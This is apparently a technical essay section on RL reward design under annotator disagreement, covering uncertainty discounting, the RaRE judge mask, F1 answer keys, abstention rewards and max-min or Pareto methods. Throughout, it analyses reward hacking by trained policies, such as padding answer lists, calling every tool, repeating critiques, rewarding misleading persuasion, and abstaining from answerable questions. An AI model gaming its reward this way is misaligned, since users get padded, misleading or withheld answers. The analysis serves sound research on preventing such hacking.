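R = m − k·s

Here m is the average score that annotators or reward models give a response, s is the standard deviation of those scores, and k sets the strength of the discount. The cautious percentile reward described earlier has this form, with k = 2.33 for a normal distribution. A worst-case reward uses the lowest score instead.

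The table applies both to the 6 to 4 item, with k = 1. Each annotator scores an acceptable answer 1 and an unacceptable one 0. The last two rows add a response that covers both answers, which every annotator scores 0.5, and a misleading response that persuades seven annotators in ten.

| Response | Average | Spread | Average minus spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0 |
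| B | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Covers both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0 |

The discount doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because both answers lose 0.49 and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. It matters only if the policy can write something that divides people less. The response that covers both answers beats A once k exceeds about 0.2. The developer may want that response, but a vague one that nobody minds would benefit in the same way.

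Discounting also makes persuasion more valuable. The misleading response leads A by 0.10 before the discount and by 0.13 after it, because a larger majority means less divided votes and therefore a smaller discount.

The worst-case reward gives A and B the same score, so the policy learns nothing about which is more popular. A single dissenter among 100 annotators reduces a response's reward to zero.

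### Too few labels or real disagreement?

More labels shrink the standard error of the estimated share who choose A, but the standard deviation of the votes stays at 0.49. A discount based on the standard error therefore shrinks as labels accumulate. A discount based on the standard deviation does not, so it steers the policy away from divisive responses even when the developer knows exactly how people are split.

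Disagreement among reward models mostly reflects a lack of data. If five reward models each learned from plenty of votes on the 6 to 4 item, they would all learn a reward gap of about 0.41. Their disagreement could therefore help identify unfamiliar responses, but not responses that raters disagree about.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines both kinds of uncertainty:

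score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average of several estimates of an action's value, σ_m is the spread of those estimates, and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' scores. The weights α and β were both 0.5, and λ ranged from 1 to 5. With λ = 2 and no model uncertainty, A's reward on the 6 to 4 item falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and B's from 0.40 to 0.27. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the original advantages.

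The annotators in this study were simulated, and the policies were not language models. In the main experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal worth 10 points and a trap that gave a visible reward but lowered the agent's true score. An ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while the agent with the discount almost never did. Discounting for model uncertainty alone reduced this to about four visits, and discounting for annotator disagreement alone reduced it to about nine.

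One simulated annotator gave stable scores, another consistently overrated the traps, and a third scored them erratically, so the annotators disagreed most where the reward was wrong. Singha's theory also assumes that uncertainty is higher where the reward's errors are larger. The experiment shows that discounting can work when disagreement is concentrated where a reward is flawed, but it can't show that human annotators disagree in this way.

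The study reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the averages it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. The agent's true return was much better than the ordinary agent's −19.8, but still negative.

Dividing by uncertainty would also be risky with an RLHF reward model, because the zero point of its rewards is arbitrary. Suppose response X has a reward of 2, which is halved to 1 for uncertainty, and response Y has an undiscounted reward of 0.9, so X scores higher. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the preference the model predicts between them, but the discounted scores become 3.5 for X and 5.9 for Y, so Y scores higher. If rewards are negative, dividing raises an uncertain response's score, for example from −2 to −1.

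### Dropping responses that divide the judges

A developer can also skip disputed responses altogether. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, do this with RaRE, a method in which two AI judges rate each response from 1 to 5 against a rubric. RaRE reads the probability p(n) that a judge gives to each rating n, and calculates the judge's expected rating E and confidence c:

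E = Σ n·p(n)

c = 1 / (1 + variance of the judge's rating)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5(c₁ + c₂))

Suppose one judge is certain of a 5, while the other is evenly split between 3 and 5. Their confidences are 1 and 0.5, so the weighted rating is 4.67, compared with 4.5 for a plain average. The weighting is reasonable if the second judge is confused, but if that judge has correctly recognized that the response is open to dispute, it favors the judge that missed this.

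The mask then drops a response if

|E₁ − E₂| / 4 > τ

With τ = 0.30, RaRE drops responses on which the judges differ by more than 1.2 points. It replaces a dropped response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses to the same prompt. The dropped response then has an advantage of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

If two judges vote like randomly drawn annotators, they agree on the 6 to 4 item 52 percent of the time. The mask then keeps the item, and the policy learns the judges' answer as if everyone agreed. When the judges disagree, a plain average already gives A and B the same reward. The mask therefore adds little on a question with only two answers.

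The mask matters more when the judges disagree about only some of the responses to a prompt. Suppose one response gets ratings of 5 and 1, while the others get 2 from both judges. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the disputed response because it has the highest average, but the mask prevents this.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts for 100 steps and tested it on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, but it was also one of the training judges, so GLM-5.3-Flash regraded many of them.

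| Reward during training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average and mask | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 33.0 | – |
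| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average and mask | 29.5 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights and mask (full RaRE) | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Plain averaging did not beat the best single judge. Masking about 5 percent of the responses raised its score from 30.7 to 34.7, above the best single judge's 33.9, but the masked version scored below DeepSeek alone when GLM-5.3-Flash was the grader. Full RaRE scored highest with both graders.

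The mask's own contribution is less clear. With plain averages of DeepSeek's and GPT-4o-mini's ratings, the masked version scored well below either judge alone. In another test, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and the second judge was used only to decide which responses to drop. This raised the score from 33.9 to 34.2.

The results also changed erratically with the threshold. On 1,000 test prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4 without a mask, 27.3 with 2 percent of responses dropped, 33.0 with 5 percent and 30.1 with 9 percent. It is hard to see why dropping 2 percent would lower the score so much if dropping 5 percent raises it. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain this, and the reported confidence intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of test prompts. For full RaRE, the researchers chose the threshold on half of the prompts, and the score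 held up on the other half.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RaRE scored 41.2 percent and the best single judge scored 40.6 percent. The difference was not significant over five training runs. The mask dropped 24 percent of responses on this set.

### Does the mask remove hard cases?

Many of the dropped responses may not have been contested. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge. The mask dropped 25 percent of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6 percent of the dropped responses.

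In one example, a rubric required the response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The response argued the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. People could reasonably disagree about the ethics, but the rubric specified an answer, and GPT-4o-mini misapplied it. Dropping the response prevented an undeserved reward, but it also discarded DeepSeek's correct low rating, which could have taught the policy to avoid such answers.

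The mask compares the judges' raw ratings, so it would drop every response if one judge always gave 1.5 points more than the other, even though both ranked the responses identically. Subtracting each judge's average rating first would avoid this.

Like any check based on disagreement, the mask misses errors that both judges share. Both judges may overrate long responses, in which case the mask won't remove the incentive to write them. When Liu and colleagues trained separate policies, each against a single judge, the share of responses reaching a 4,000-character limit rose from 4 percent to 43 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 76 percent with DeepSeek. They also warn that the mask could discard cases in which only one judge flags a safety problem.

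### Answer keys with more than one answer

If A and B are both defensible, the answer key can list both. But giving full reward for either would teach the policy nothing about the 6 to 4 item, and a reward for any response that contains an accepted answer invites the policy to list many. A common compromise is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct answers given / (answers given + answers in the key)

If the key contains both A and B, an F1 reward gives 0.67 for answering A alone and 1 for answering "A and B". *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer version for question answering, which gives 0.1 if no answer matches and 1 − 0.4(1 − F1) otherwise.

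The incentives change if the answer key is incomplete. In the next table, the key accepts only one answer to the 6 to 4 item, the one given by a randomly drawn annotator.

| Response | Contains the accepted answer | F1 | *A²Search* reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| A, B and eight wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Under F1, listing both answers scores higher than giving A alone whenever fewer than two thirds of annotators favor A. This seems reasonable on a contested item, but the same calculation applies when the policy is unsure of a fact. Under the softer reward, even a list of ten answers scores slightly higher than A alone.

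To find missing answers, Zhang and colleagues had five search models answer each of 49,938 questions 16 times. Four AI verifiers then checked the evidence for answers that differed from the key, and an answer counted as valid if at least three accepted it. People agreed with 96 of 100 sampled decisions. The process found additional valid answers for 19 percent of the questions, and for 27.6 percent of those from one dataset, MuSiQue. For example, one question asked where an Ottoman sultan died, and both Constantinople and a palace in the city were correct.

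A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the expanded keys had an average F1 of 48.4 percent on four benchmarks that list one answer per question. A control model trained on the same questions with single-answer keys scored 44.4 percent. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expanded keys, because only the first model could list several answers, and F1 gives partial credit for that.

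The model gave an average of 1.51 answers per question, so it had not learned to write long lists. It may still have hedged somewhat, because the researchers found extra valid answers for only 8 to 20 percent of questions in the four benchmarks. That would suggest an average closer to 1.2, although their search could have missed some valid answers.

### When policies list everything

Other experiments have produced clear cases of answer listing. In the most relevant one, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions in video clips. People had labeled the clips in their own words, and the reward measured how well the model's words matched theirs. The reward did not penalize synonyms, and every additional word was another chance to match, so the model wrote long lists of emotions.

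Lian and colleagues tried three penalties for naming more emotions than the annotators had. All three stopped the long lists and lowered the score only slightly, from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. One penalty multiplies the reward by the number of words in the key divided by the number in the response. On the 6 to 4 item with a single-answer key, "A and B" would earn 0.50 and A alone 0.60. The penalty would therefore discourage honest reports of disagreement as well as padding, and the policy would stop reporting the minority's answer.

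Similar behavior has appeared on tasks where annotator disagreement was not the issue. *R1-Searcher* (2025) rewarded responses for containing the right answer and got long responses with irrelevant material. *ZeroSearch* (2025) also reported overlong answers, which were more likely to include the right one, and switched to an F1 reward. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrote video searches learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a policy for chemistry tools called every tool when the reward counted only how many of the right ones it used. Penalizing unnecessary calls raised its F1 from 33 to 95 percent.

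F1 doesn't prevent every form of padding. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques that matched human ones. The model wrote too many critiques when it was rewarded for covering the human points, and switching to an F1-based reward eventually led it to repeat identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose, while the separate reward for the outcome fell.

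Fixing the number of answers removes the incentive to add more. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* asks for exactly K different answers and rewards each one that is in the answer key. With K = 2, "A, B" and "B, A" both earn full reward on the 6 to 4 item, even though A is more popular. Adding a Brier score for the confidence in each answer lets the policy show that difference.

On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the method without confidences raised the share of correct answers among three from 62 to 79 percent, but single-answer accuracy fell from 50 to 42 percent. A model trained to give one diagnosis also scored 42 percent when asked for three at once, so the drop may come more from the format than from the reward. Requiring a fixed number of answers, K, also forces the policy to add wrong ones when only one is right.

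### Paying the policy not to answer

A policy that can't report both answers could decline to choose. A common reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero when p > λ/(1 + λ). The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains. With λ = 1, abstaining pays below 50 percent confidence, and with λ = 3 it pays below 75 percent. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a fixed positive reward for abstaining. For a general payment a, the threshold is (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

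On the 6 to 4 item with a randomly drawn annotator, answering A earns 0.2 on average when λ = 1 and −0.2 when λ = 2. The policy should start abstaining once λ exceeds 1.5. But if the key is always A, a policy that has learned the key never gains by abstaining. Users also can't tell from an abstention, or from a single confidence score, whether people disagree or the policy is unsure of the facts.

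Too high a reward for abstaining encourages the policy to avoid questions it could answer. If wrong answers earn 0 and abstaining earns 0.7, the policy maximizes its reward by declining every question it has less than a 70 percent chance of getting right. Even an abstention reward that suits the trained policy can cause problems early in training. With λ = 1, a policy that gets 30 percent of its answers right earns −0.4 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Once all its responses to a prompt are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so GRPO has no learning signal and the policy stops learning to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such effects in theory and cites earlier reports of an "abstention trap".

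*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. If a share p̂ of the attempted answers in a group are right, abstaining earns 1 − 2p̂. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so attempting the question earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, and abstaining is better only when p̂ is below 50 percent. Compared with a fixed abstention reward of 0, the adjustment doubles the difference between the two rewards but keeps the same threshold. When every attempt fails, abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, so the policy has no incentive to keep attempting a question it might have learned to answer.

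Offering no reward for abstaining also has drawbacks. Tu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained to imitate a reasoning model left 76. Accuracy on the questions both attempted was almost the same. This suggests that imitation training, like reinforcement learning, can remove abstentions.

A clarifying question can be more useful than abstaining, but only for some kinds of disagreement. If asking carries a penalty c, and the user's reply raises the policy's chance of giving an acceptable answer from p to p′, asking is better than answering immediately when p′ − c > p. When annotators split 6 to 4 because the prompt was unclear, a reply might raise that chance from 60 to 95 percent. With c = 0.1, the expected reward would then be 0.85 for asking and 0.60 for answering immediately. When they split over an unsettled fact, the reply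 wouldn't help, and the expected reward for asking would be only 0.50. Rewarding the final answer therefore encourages useful questions, while a fixed reward for asking would also encourage pointless ones. As with a coding agent's report of a faulty test, the reward should depend on whether the question identified a real problem.

### Protecting the minority

All the rewards so far treat annotators as interchangeable. A max-min reward instead divides them into groups and chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off group:

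maximize over policies: the lowest average reward of any group

On the 6 to 4 item, a policy that answers A with probability q gives an average reward of q to the group that prefers A and 1 − q to the other. The lower of the two is highest at q = 0.5, so a policy that maximizes it answers A half the time. It would do the same if the groups split 99 to 1. This protects the minority, but average agreement on the 6 to 4 item falls from 0.60 under majority rule to 0.50.

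The minimum has to be taken across the groups' average scores over many responses. If each response's reward were the lowest score any group gave it, A and B would both earn zero, as they do under the worst-case discount.

A small group with extreme views can gain a great deal of influence. If 59 percent of annotators accept only A, 40 percent accept only B, and 1 percent accept only a refusal, the max-min policy gives each response a third of the time, and average agreement falls to 33 percent. The policy can even refuse every time. This happens if one group scores A and B at 0 and a refusal at 0.1, while everyone else scores a refusal at 0.2 and the other two answers higher, because answering A or B would give the first group a lower score.

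A group could also gain influence by reporting scores lower than its true ones. Measuring each group's reward relative to the best it could achieve would reduce the influence of groups that score everything low, but someone would still have to decide which groups count.

Pareto methods avoid choosing a single compromise. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one group without being worse for another. On the 6 to 4 item, always answering A and always answering B are both Pareto-optimal, whatever the sizes of the groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore keep a set of policies or reward functions, and a developer can later choose the one that suits a particular user.

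Their method builds this set without information about who belongs to which group. It puts all the recorded preferences in random order and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that agree with each preference. If no remaining candidate agrees, it keeps them all and moves on. It repeats this with new random orders, then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and starts again. If the dataset contained only the ten votes on the 6 to 4 item, the first vote in each order would determine which candidates were kept, so about 60 percent of the selected candidates would favor A and 40 percent would favor B.

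The same process can preserve mistakes. One careless vote among 100 would come first in about 1 percent of the random orders, and a candidate that agreed with it could survive. The researchers prove that the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal, but only if the preferences contain no noise. A Pareto-optimal policy also need not be the best one for any real group.

In the jailbreak test described earlier, the method reduced how often a reward model gave harmful responses the higher score, but the test did not include training a language model on those rewards. Letting users choose among policies also works better for matters of taste than for facts. On a factual question with one right answer, a user who already believes the answer is B could end up with a policy that always answers B.
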